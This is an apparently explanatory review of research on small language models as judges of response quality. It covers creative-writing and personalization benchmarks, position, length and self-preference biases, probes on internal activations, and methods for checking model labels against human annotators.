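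The benefit of size is small even where it appears. The researchers trained the WorldPM models further on three ordinary preference data sets and again adjusted for style. The table compares their accuracy on Arena votes with their accuracy on knowledge questions from the MMLU-Pro test, in per cent:

| Further training data | Arena votes, 7B | Arena votes, 72B | Knowledge, 7B | Knowledge, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
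| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.9 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 63.9 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 75.1 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 66.8 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 79.3 |

A model ten times larger gains 8 to 9 points on knowledge questions but only 2 to 3 on votes. Using a small model therefore sacrifices much less performance when predicting opinions than when checking facts.

### Judging writing without obvious errors

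Another way to test whether models judge taste or just detect errors is to remove the texts with errors. Ying, Li and colleagues did this for creative writing in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). They had 20 language models write poems, stories, speeches and other texts, and discarded about 15% for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of texts entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

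Four reward models that score each text averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages, and 14 prompted judges, most of them large, averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors.

The low scores fit that conclusion, but they would probably be about as low if the annotators' preferences had little in common. The filter does not rule this out, because when three annotators each choose between two texts, at least two always agree.

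RM-Mistral-7B, which simply scores each text, did better than the averages suggest, reaching 62.6% in English. With 1,200 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the model had clearly learned something about what the annotators liked.

The results table probably also contains a copying error. In English, AceMath, a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics, and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Gemma-2 have identical scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Leaving out one of the two rows would raise the average for scoring models only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.5%.

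The filter also did not fully remove differences in length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). A baseline that always picked the longer text would show how accurate a judge could be using length alone.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, with one model ranging from 18% to 62%. But some genres have very few pairs. The percentages for Chinese poetry are consistent with a set of 11 pairs, in which case the 18% would be two correct answers. Swings of that size are weak evidence of whether a model understands poetry.

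### Can a small model learn taste?

Training a model on many judgements of one kind of writing is a better way to tell whether the labels lack signal or the model lacks skill. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used short stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. It compared pairs of stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred.

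Upvotes also depend on how many people see a story, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner had appeared later than the loser. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

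| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 59.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 65.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| Llama (8B), trained reward model | 78% |

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to answer only "A" or "B", did about as well as the trained Llama. Size hardly mattered for judges of this kind, and Fein and colleagues suggest that a model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters could perform similarly.

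When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losers, so the models probably did not predict the labels by detecting mistakes. The labels do seem to reflect some shared taste, which small models can learn from enough suitable examples.

Careful selection of training pairs mattered more than quantity. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on more than a million pairs without length balancing levelled off at 70%, and it usually preferred the longer story. A model trained without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65%. Both did worse than a model trained on the smaller, cleaner set.

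Predicting upvotes is easier than predicting one person's choice because an upvote count combines the opinions of many readers. Those readers all use one forum, though, and other people may not share their taste. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the trained Llama model scored highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time, a narrow gap between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Either the crowdworkers only partly shared the forum's taste, or the stories were too alike for people to have strong preferences.

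### Does it help to reason first?

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese on WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues infer that predicting subjective preferences may require explicit reasoning.

But 81.8% is the best score among three such models. The other 7-billion-parameter model, built from a DeepSeek model, scored 56.8% in English. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 62.5%, no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which does not reason.

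The 81.8% may be wrong. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists only 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs, although its figures for the other models are within a point of the original ones. The model's 85.9% on English scriptwriting, one of the genre scores behind the 81.8%, is also odd. The other models' scores in that genre fit a set of 22 or 23 pairs, but 85.9% does not. With 23 pairs, 19 correct answers would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%. The figure would be possible only as an average over several runs.

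Other tests offer little evidence that reasoning helps models judge writing. Among the prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English with high reasoning effort, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning about stories before giving a verdict, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. In *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model that writes out its judgement did worse on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning tasks (65.7%), while a Skywork model that only gives scores did slightly better on writing (67.7%, against 65.9% on reasoning tasks).

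One possible cause is that developers usually train judge models by rewarding them whenever their verdict matches the label. A judge that writes a poor argument and then guesses will still be right half the time, so training also reinforces poor arguments.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with 12,000 human-written critiques. They trained a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a pair should cover, and to mark each point as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. When the judge reached the right verdict, its reward was higher if its critique covered more of the points correctly. The helper also supplied such lists for 48,000 pairs that had labels but no human critique. After training, the judge works without the helper.

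The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the story pairs from LitBench and on WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality:

| Judge | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| Rewarded for verdict and critique | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, before training | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 66.7 | 61.9 |
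| Rewarded for verdict and critique | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Checking the critiques added 2 to 5 points compared with rewarding the verdict alone, so better reasoning can help a small judge with subjective choices. But on LitBench, the 12-billion-parameter judge still trails the smaller models that give no reasons and that Fein and colleagues trained on stories alone. For a developer with enough labels of the right kind, training on them seems more useful than teaching the judge to reason.

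### What if the model knows who is judging?

If people want different things, a model should do better when told what a particular person wants. Jia and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions, by giving the model one of GPT-4o's criteria with each pair of responses. A prompted Qwen3-4B followed the criterion 86% of the time when the criterion favoured the response the user had chosen, but 79% of the time when it favoured the other response, so the model still leaned towards the more popular choice. After training, it followed the criterion 97% of the time in both cases. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 93%, but one with 0.6 billion reached only 64 to 68%.

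The trained model's average accuracy on new topics dropped from 96% to 71% when it scored the two responses separately instead of processing them together, probably because a criterion such as "detailed" only makes sense as a comparison.

These figures do not show that the model can predict a real person's choice, because GPT-4o wrote each criterion after seeing both responses and knowing which one the criterion should favour. The criterion therefore largely reveals the answer. The experiment shows that a small model can apply an explicitly stated preference, and that changing the preference can change which chatbot ranks first. Of 12 chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last for in-depth answers, and the two swapped places for concise ones.

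A developer has to infer a person's taste from a few earlier choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. A language model first guesses why the user preferred each response, and the method keeps only the explanations that led to the right prediction. The model then uses these explanations to write a short description of the user, called a persona. Finally, the method selects the past choices that best help to predict others and adds them, with the persona, to the judge's prompt.

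The researchers tested Llama models of three sizes on the choices of Arena users and of participants in PRISM, an international study focused on values and controversial topics. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, nothing about the user | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Prompted, with demographic details | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
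| Prompted, with persona or past choices (best version) | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Trained reward model, nothing about the user | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Trained reward model, with persona | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

The prompted 8-billion-parameter judge gained about 8 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM. The 3-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing from personas and past choices, although demographic details helped it on PRISM. The gains also depend on the model, since Qwen3-8B improved by less than a point on both data sets.

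Training on many users' choices helped far more than adding personal information. A reward model trained this way, with no information about the individual, beat every prompted judge in the table, and adding personas made no clear difference to it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompted judges because the researchers kept pairs on which five such judges disagreed, which pushes a prompted judge's starting accuracy towards 50%.

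The personas may have been too vague. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a chatbot, so the researchers could check whether each persona matched its user. Personas written by the 8-billion-parameter model matched their own user 50% of the time and a randomly chosen user 46 to 47% of the time, so most of their content would apparently have suited almost anyone.

Richer information about each person might work better. The 7-billion-parameter model in *PersRM-R1* (2025) reached about 94% on two test sets, CCAT and CMCC, when given samples associated with each person. But both test sets are collections of texts by known authors, and how someone writes may not reveal how they want a chatbot to respond. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that users' own descriptions of their preferences made o3 more accurate on PRISM, but o3 is a large model.

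People other than the user also find it hard to judge whether a response suits that user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately on this. Reward models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters correlated with the annotators' ratings at about 0.3, similar to much larger judges such as GPT-5.4. The paper argues that ideally the user should judge.

A longer record of each user's choices may be the most promising source of information. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each past choice added, up to the 15 they tested. They could not test whether the gains continue, because no public data set followed real users over hundreds of conversations.

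## What mistakes do small judges make, and what causes them?

The small judges in *PRIMEAPE* often chose whichever response came first, and often named a winner where people saw a tie. On average, they favoured long responses less than most of the larger judges did. A model can give a wrong verdict even when it has the information for a right one. On pairs built to mislead judges, a simple classifier trained on the judge's internal activations matched the human labels far more often than the judge's own verdicts did. On ordinary preference votes, the classifier did little better than the verdicts.

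### Choosing the first response

Mikhailov and colleagues gave each judge every *PRIMEAPE* pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. A judge that picks the first response both times has chosen each response once, so its verdicts contain no information about which is better. The table shows what happened after the swap, as a percentage of comparisons. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

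| Judge | Same verdict both times | First position both times | Second position both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1 | 45.7 | 3.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 34.0 | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 41.9 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B picked the first response in both orderings more often than it gave a consistent verdict. Phi-4-mini was slightly more inconsistent than Llama-3.1-8B, but unlike Llama, it mostly switched between a tie and a winner. Its main problem seems to be an inconsistent threshold for choosing a winner over a tie.

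These figures cover only comparisons where the judge gave a readable verdict in both orders. For the small judges, that is 55 to 65% of comparisons. Nobody knows how the judges would have behaved on the rest.

Across all twelve judges, the bias towards the first position was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness. It was about twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

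A preference for the first position can raise a judge's score. When *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators named a winner, they chose the first response in 58 to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety, so a judge that favours the first response gets some answers right by luck. The benefit was small here, as swapping the responses lowered the judges' average macro-F1 only from 38.3 to 37.5. The annotators may also have had a position bias, but they labelled each pair in only one order, so the data cannot show whether they did.

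### Naming a winner where people see none

Most *PRIMEAPE* judges called too few ties. The results for the three English prompts suggest that for some models this tendency depends on the prompt's wording. The table gives macro-F1 on safety, with the share of readable verdicts across all criteria in brackets. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 32.6 on macro-F1.

| Judge | Numbered lines | Bulleted "A/B/Tie" lines | Plain "A/B/Tie" lines |
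|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 36.2 (99%) | 12.3 (52%) | 30.6 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 (99%) | 3.7 (31%) | 3.1 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 (85%) | 7.4 (69%) | 8.7 (98%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.9 (100%) | 10.7 (100%) | 8.2 (100%) |

The clearest evidence that prompt wording affects verdicts comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Its score fell by two thirds or more when the wording changed, and formatting cannot be the reason because all its verdicts were readable with every prompt. With the numbered prompt, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B both scored slightly better than a judge that always answers "tie". Llama-3.1-8B did badly with all three prompts, so it does seem to avoid ties regardless of wording.

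The wording of the safety question may also matter. In the numbered prompt, the question is which response is "less harmful", and two harmless responses are plainly equal on that. In the plain prompt, the question is which is "safer and more appropriate", which leaves more room to find a difference. The prompts also differ in other ways, and Mikhailov and colleagues did not test this wording separately.

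### Preferring longer responses

People often prefer the longer of two responses, so a judge that does the same is not necessarily biased. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore measured how much more often a judge favoured the longer response than annotators did on the same comparisons, counting a tie as half a choice for each response. On average, annotators favoured the longer response 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%.

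Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more than people did. GPT-4o-mini exceeded people by the most, at 11.3 percentage points, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 9.9. The small judges were close to people. Llama-3.1-8B was 1.8 points above them, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini were 1.9 and 2.0 points below.

That does not make them better judges of length, because position bias can hide length bias. A judge that always picks the first response will pick the longer one in one of the two orders, or 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B picked the same position in both orders on 49% of comparisons. If it favoured the longer response about 58% of the time overall, it must have done so about 66% of the time on the other comparisons. That would be roughly 6 points more than people, close to the 6.5-point average for the nine larger judges. This estimate is rough because people may have favoured length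 more or less often on those comparisons.

The averages also combine opposite results from different languages. Llama-3.1-8B favoured longer responses 10.3 points more than people did in English and 14.7 points less in Hindi. Hindi annotators chose the longer response unusually often (77% of the time, averaged over criteria), so a judge whose verdicts are partly arbitrary will choose it less often than they did.

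For all twelve judges together, the excess was largest on naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest on relevance (1.4 points). On overall quality, there was no excess when the two responses differed in length by less than a quarter, but it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also contain different material, so these comparisons cannot prove that the judges responded to length itself.

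Length also helps explain how judges handle ties. When people saw no difference but the judge named a winner, it chose the longer response 69% of the time. Judges that declare too few ties therefore make extra errors that mostly favour whichever chatbot writes more, and these errors can reverse a ranking.

### Favouring related models

A judge may also favour responses written by itself or by a model from the same family. To detect this, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's responses than annotators did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. They subtracted it because all judges may favour something about the related model's style that people don't care about. For example, if a Llama judge favours a Llama chatbot 8 points more than people do, and the unrelated judges favour it 3 points more, the self-preference is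 5 points.

Llama-3.1-8B was the only small judge that could be tested for favouring its own model family, because none of the chatbots that wrote the responses belonged to the other judges' families, Qwen and Phi. It favoured the responses of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by 5.3 and 5.2 points. On overall quality, it favoured the newer of the two by 10.0 points and the older by 1.7.

In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related chatbot, the judge favoured the chatbot's responses by 5 to 11 points. But family membership does not reliably predict this bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. A developer who uses a small Llama to compare a new Llama chatbot with a competitor's can expect some bias, but cannot assume its size or direction.

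### Errors that judges share

In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges, all of them large, often made the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a vote among them can cancel. Overall, each judge was wrong on about 38% of comparisons, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. The judges also agreed with each other more than with people (an average kappa of 0.46 against 0.28, and 0.47 against 0.24 on naturalness).

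All five judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator on 8.9% of comparisons. This happened most often on overall quality (12.8%) and naturalness (11.2%). In 57% of these unanimous errors, the judges preferred one response where the annotator had recorded a tie.

Some of this may come from the labels rather than the judges, because only one annotator labeled each comparison. Five judges that always predicted the popular choice would all agree with each other, and all five would be marked wrong whenever the annotator held a minority view.

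Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more varied. Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as other pairs did (average kappa of 0.30 and 0.29), although the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas agreed much more closely (0.64). A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on macro-F1, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A vote of all twelve, including the small ones, scored 45.7.

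### Good arguments for the wrong verdict

A judge's rationale usually supports its verdict even when the verdict is wrong, according to the human check in English, Norwegian and Urdu. In one comparison, about the unique selling points of an online survey tool, the annotator preferred response A on overall quality because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B, and its rationale was that B focused on features that distinguish one survey tool from others, while A mixed in general benefits of online software.

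To test this at scale, Mikhailov and colleagues used a language model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. They gave it each rationale with three statements (A is better, B is better, both are equally good) and took the most strongly implied statement as the rationale's conclusion. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the rationale's conclusion matched it about 66% of the time.

The automatic method probably understates how coherent the rationales are. In the human check, readers agreed with it on 72% of 390 rationales. They found that rationales supported the judge's verdict about as often when the verdict was wrong (87%) as when it was right (85%), and they marked 1.8% of rationales as contradicting themselves.

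The small judges' rationales matched their verdicts 60 to 64% of the time according to the automatic method, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap may come from the method, since clumsy or very long text is harder to classify. Phi-4-mini, for example, wrote 134 words on average when asked for one or two sentences on a single criterion.

Rationales for wrong verdicts covered less of the annotator's reasoning than rationales for right ones, with average coverage scores of 21 to 23 out of 100, compared with 36 to 39. But measuring coverage requires the annotator's written reasons, so it can't help identify wrong verdicts unless the human label is already available.

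### Is the information missing?

A model could give a wrong verdict because nothing inside it distinguishes the better response, or because it has that information but doesn't use it in its output. To tell these causes apart, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better, often because it is longer or more polished.

Averaging each judge's scores for the two responses over both orders cancels any preference for position. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, averaging lowered agreement with human labels from 48.3% to 45.6%, which is worse than guessing, and 72% of the judges scored below 50%. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. Position bias had been pulling accuracy on the adversarial pairs towards 50%, and removing it exposed the judges' preference for the response that looked better.

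Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe for each judge, leaving the judge itself unchanged:

1. They ran the judge on a pair and stopped at the point where it was about to produce its verdict. At that point every layer of the model has computed an internal state, which is a list of several thousand numbers.
2. They recorded these states, did the same with the responses swapped, and combined the two so that position cancelled out.
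3. They compressed the result to 48 numbers per pair.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability that people prefer A. The human labels determined the weights.
5. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had served as a test.

The probes matched 84.6% of the labels. A simpler version matched 75.8% using one number per layer, obtained by applying the model's own final step to each layer's state as if that layer were the last. For a judge with 40 layers, it learns only 41 values.

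### Has the probe only learned length?

The shorter response in these pairs is usually the better one, so always picking it scores 79.9% without any language model. A probe trained on the labels could simply learn that rule, because a model's internal states reflect text length.

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position, headings, lists and bold text. They estimated the part of each probe input that these features could predict, subtracted it, and trained the probe on the rest. The probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%.

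They compared this figure with a control, for which they randomly shuffled the human labels across the pairs and retrained the probe in the same way. Shuffled labels have no connection with the responses, so an accuracy well above 50% would reveal a flaw in the procedure, such as test pairs leaking into training. The control scored 50.7%. For all 50 judges, the probe without surface features beat its control.

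Another test used only pairs in which length did not help predict the label. On these pairs, the simpler probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdicts scored 48.2%. Length therefore accounts for much of the probe's lead over the verdicts, but on this benchmark a gap of about 20 points seems to come from something else, which might include unmeasured surface features.

The comparison also favours the probe because the probe is trained on human labels from the same benchmark and the judge is not, so the probe can learn what these particular annotators rewarded. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2, and even pooling training data from several benchmarks gained only about 3 points on a new one. If the internal states contained a general measure of quality that was missing from the output, a probe would probably transfer better than this.

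Developers can also use the same labels to train the judge. With 256 labels on LLMBar, the average accuracy of four judges rose from 43.7% to 77.4% with the simpler probe and to 88.1% with low-rank adaptation. On a set of safety preferences, where accuracy was 66.7% before training, low-rank adaptation raised it to 75.3%, but the probe lowered it to 59.2%.

### Changing the activations

Even if a probe can predict a label from a model's internal states, those states may not affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether they do by changing the states of 41 judges while the models were running.

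One experiment ran a judge on a pair of responses in both orders, then copied the internal state at one layer from the second run into the first and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the verdict changed, that state contained enough information to determine it. The experiment repeated this at ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which most verdicts changed.

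The verdict was largely settled at a median of 58% of the way through the model, well before it appeared in a form that the model's final step could use. Applying that step to each layer did not reveal the verdict until 91% of the way through. In a model with 32 layers, those depths are roughly layers 19 and 29. The exact layers are uncertain because there were so few pairs and depths, but the order was the same in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

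Position bias seems to depend partly on a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In experiments, switching off the heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, which suggests that these heads do the same thing whatever the text is about.

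To remove length bias, the researchers found a direction in the judges' internal states that tracked response length and removed everything along it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, where 0 means no bias, but the judges agreed with human labels no more often than before. Removing a bias can leave a judge that still makes mistakes for other reasons, or one that has lost a cue that was right half the time.

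These experiments do not show that a judge uses the information the probe finds. The judges whose verdicts could be changed earliest were not the ones that gained most from a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore avoid claiming that a judge "knows" the right answer when its verdict is wrong.

### Little to recover on ordinary preferences

The adversarial pairs are an extreme case. The table gives the 50 judges' average accuracy on all eight benchmarks, in per cent. The first column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length.

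| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Arena votes | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
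| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over a single verdict tends to be larger where length predicts the label better (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe only where length alone predicts at least about 75% of labels. Below that, showing the judge each pair in both orders gives most of the benefit without requiring any labels.

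On Anthropic's data, the probe beats a single verdict by 0.4 points but does worse than the averaged verdict. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled this data only about 63% of the time, so the labels may contain little signal for any method to recover. On Arena votes, the probe adds 1.5 points to the averaged verdict.

On JudgeBench, where a judge has to notice an error in a difficult answer, the probe adds almost nothing either. The models probably do lack the information here, which would fit the earlier finding that they judge such problems about as well as they solve them. But a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more complex classifier might find information that logistic regression misses.

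### Does it work for small models?

About 35 of the 50 judges have 14 billion parameters or fewer, but Mukherjee and Sitaram do not break down their results by size. The results still suggest that small models benefit too, because every judge gained on average across the eight benchmarks. The weakest quarter of judges rose from 50% to 65%, and the gap between the weakest and strongest quarters shrank from 17 points to 8, although the weakest judges are not necessarily small.

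They also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge label LLMBar pairs, then used the labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prefer the better response. When trained on the judge's verdicts, the smaller model chose correctly on 46.3% of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, using the probe's labels instead of the judge's verdicts raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 93.1%.

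In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report separate results for four small models. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama solve mathematics and science problems, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, score each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and fluency. They then tried to predict these scores, either by prompting a small model for a score or by training a probe on its internal states. The best probes mostly averaged a layer's states over the whole text instead of using only the state just before the verdict.

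The next table averages their results over the five aspects and three sets of problems. The measure is an F1 score out of 100, weighted by how common each label is. "High or low" means separating scores of 4 and 5 from the rest.

| Model | Exact score, prompted | Exact score, probe | High or low, prompted | High or low, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 52 | 52 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 49 | 46 | 78 |
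| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 53 | 52 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 51 | 58 | 78 |

The 8-billion-parameter model performs best when prompted, but size makes almost no difference for probes. Li and colleagues conclude that judging a text takes less capacity than writing one, and that small models fail mainly when they have to put the judgement into words.

Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The probes were trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores, so they may have learned patterns particular to that model, including any biases. As in Wang and Lee's test, training also fits the probes to how strictly the scorer uses the scale, so some of the gap is unrelated to what the small model can or cannot express.

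The tests are also small. High scores were far more common than low ones, so the researchers discarded solutions until all five scores were equally frequent. This left 17 to 142 solutions per test. With this mix, a predictor that labels every solution low would score about 45 on the high-or-low task, and the prompted 1-billion-parameter model scored about the same.

These probes carry over to new data no better than the ones trained on LLMBar. Li and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-1.7B on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. In their tables, the average high-or-low score falls from about 80 to 46, roughly what a probe would score by calling everything low, though they describe the results as comparable to those on familiar data. Using a probe on a small judge would therefore require labelled examples of the same kind of text the judge will label.

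## How can a small model's labels be checked and improved?

At the $5 per comparison that *PRIMEAPE* paid, having people label 50,000 pairs of responses would cost $250,000. Using the models in that project, most of them large, would cost less than $100. Teams usually compromise by having people label a few hundred pairs and a model label all of them. They can then use the human labels to check whether the model is good enough, correct the totals calculated from its labels, and help decide which pairs should go to a larger model or a person.

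### How many pairs should people label?

The formula for the margin of error, turned around, gives the number of pairs:

number of pairs = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

If the team expects the model to match about 75% of human labels and wants to measure that figure to within 4 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0016, or about 450 pairs. A margin of 2 points takes four times as many. About 450 pairs are enough whether the full collection has 50,000 pairs or five million. The pairs must be a random sample and should not include any that the team used to choose the prompt.

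Each criterion needs its own estimate, but an annotator who has read both responses can label several criteria at once. At *PRIMEAPE*'s prices, 450 comparisons with all five labels cost $2,250.

A random sample contains few examples of a rare label. If people call 94.6% of pairs ties on safety, as in *PRIMEAPE*, a random 450 pairs contain only about 24 with a difference. If the model detects half of those differences, the margin of error on that 50% detection rate is 20 percentage points. The team can instead check more of the pairs that the model marked as different. Say the model marks 2,500 pairs as different and 47,500 as ties, and people check 250 of the pairs marked different and 200 of those marked ties. The team then has to weight each checked pair by the number of pairs it represents, which is 10 for those marked different and about 238 for those marked ties.

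### Can the model replace an annotator?

A figure of 75% doesn't settle whether the model is good enough, because another annotator might have scored 70% or 90%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with the annotators themselves. At least three people label a shared set of 50 to 100 items. The test then works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside, say Anna.
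2. For each item, find what share of the other annotators agree with Anna, and what share agree with the model.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than Anna's minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
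5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Anna agrees with the other annotators better than the model does on 20 of 100 pairs, the model agrees with them better on 15, and the two tie on 65. Anna does at least as well as the model on 85% of pairs, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 80%, so Anna leads by 5 points, with a standard error of about 6. If Anna is an expert, the allowance is 20 points. Her lead is 2.5 standard errors below that, so the model wins. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points. Her lead is only 0.8 standard errors below that, so the model doesn't win. The same labels can therefore pass or fail depending on the allowance, which reflects how much accuracy the team would trade for a lower cost. The team should set the allowance before it sees the results.

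With a plain prompt, none of six models beat any of the three experts on MT-Bench, the study's only data set that compares chatbots' answers. Mistral-7B matched the experts' majority label 52% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. Passing is difficult on this data set because only about two experts labelled each item, so the test mostly compares the model's label with one other person's. Mistral-7B did pass on a much easier task, giving the star rating that a restaurant review implies.

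*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items, as in most crowdsourcing. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

On MultiPref, one of the data sets tested, agreement among annotators was 0.28 by Krippendorff's alpha, so disagreement was 0.72. Disagreement was allowed to rise by 0.07 when a model joined the panel, which meant agreement could fall to about 0.21. It fell below that limit with Llama-3.1-8B (0.12), Gemma-3-4B (0.14), Qwen3-8B (0.19) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.20). It stayed above the limit with Gemma-3-12B (0.25) and Qwen3-14B (0.26), although a model also needs a small enough margin of error to pass.

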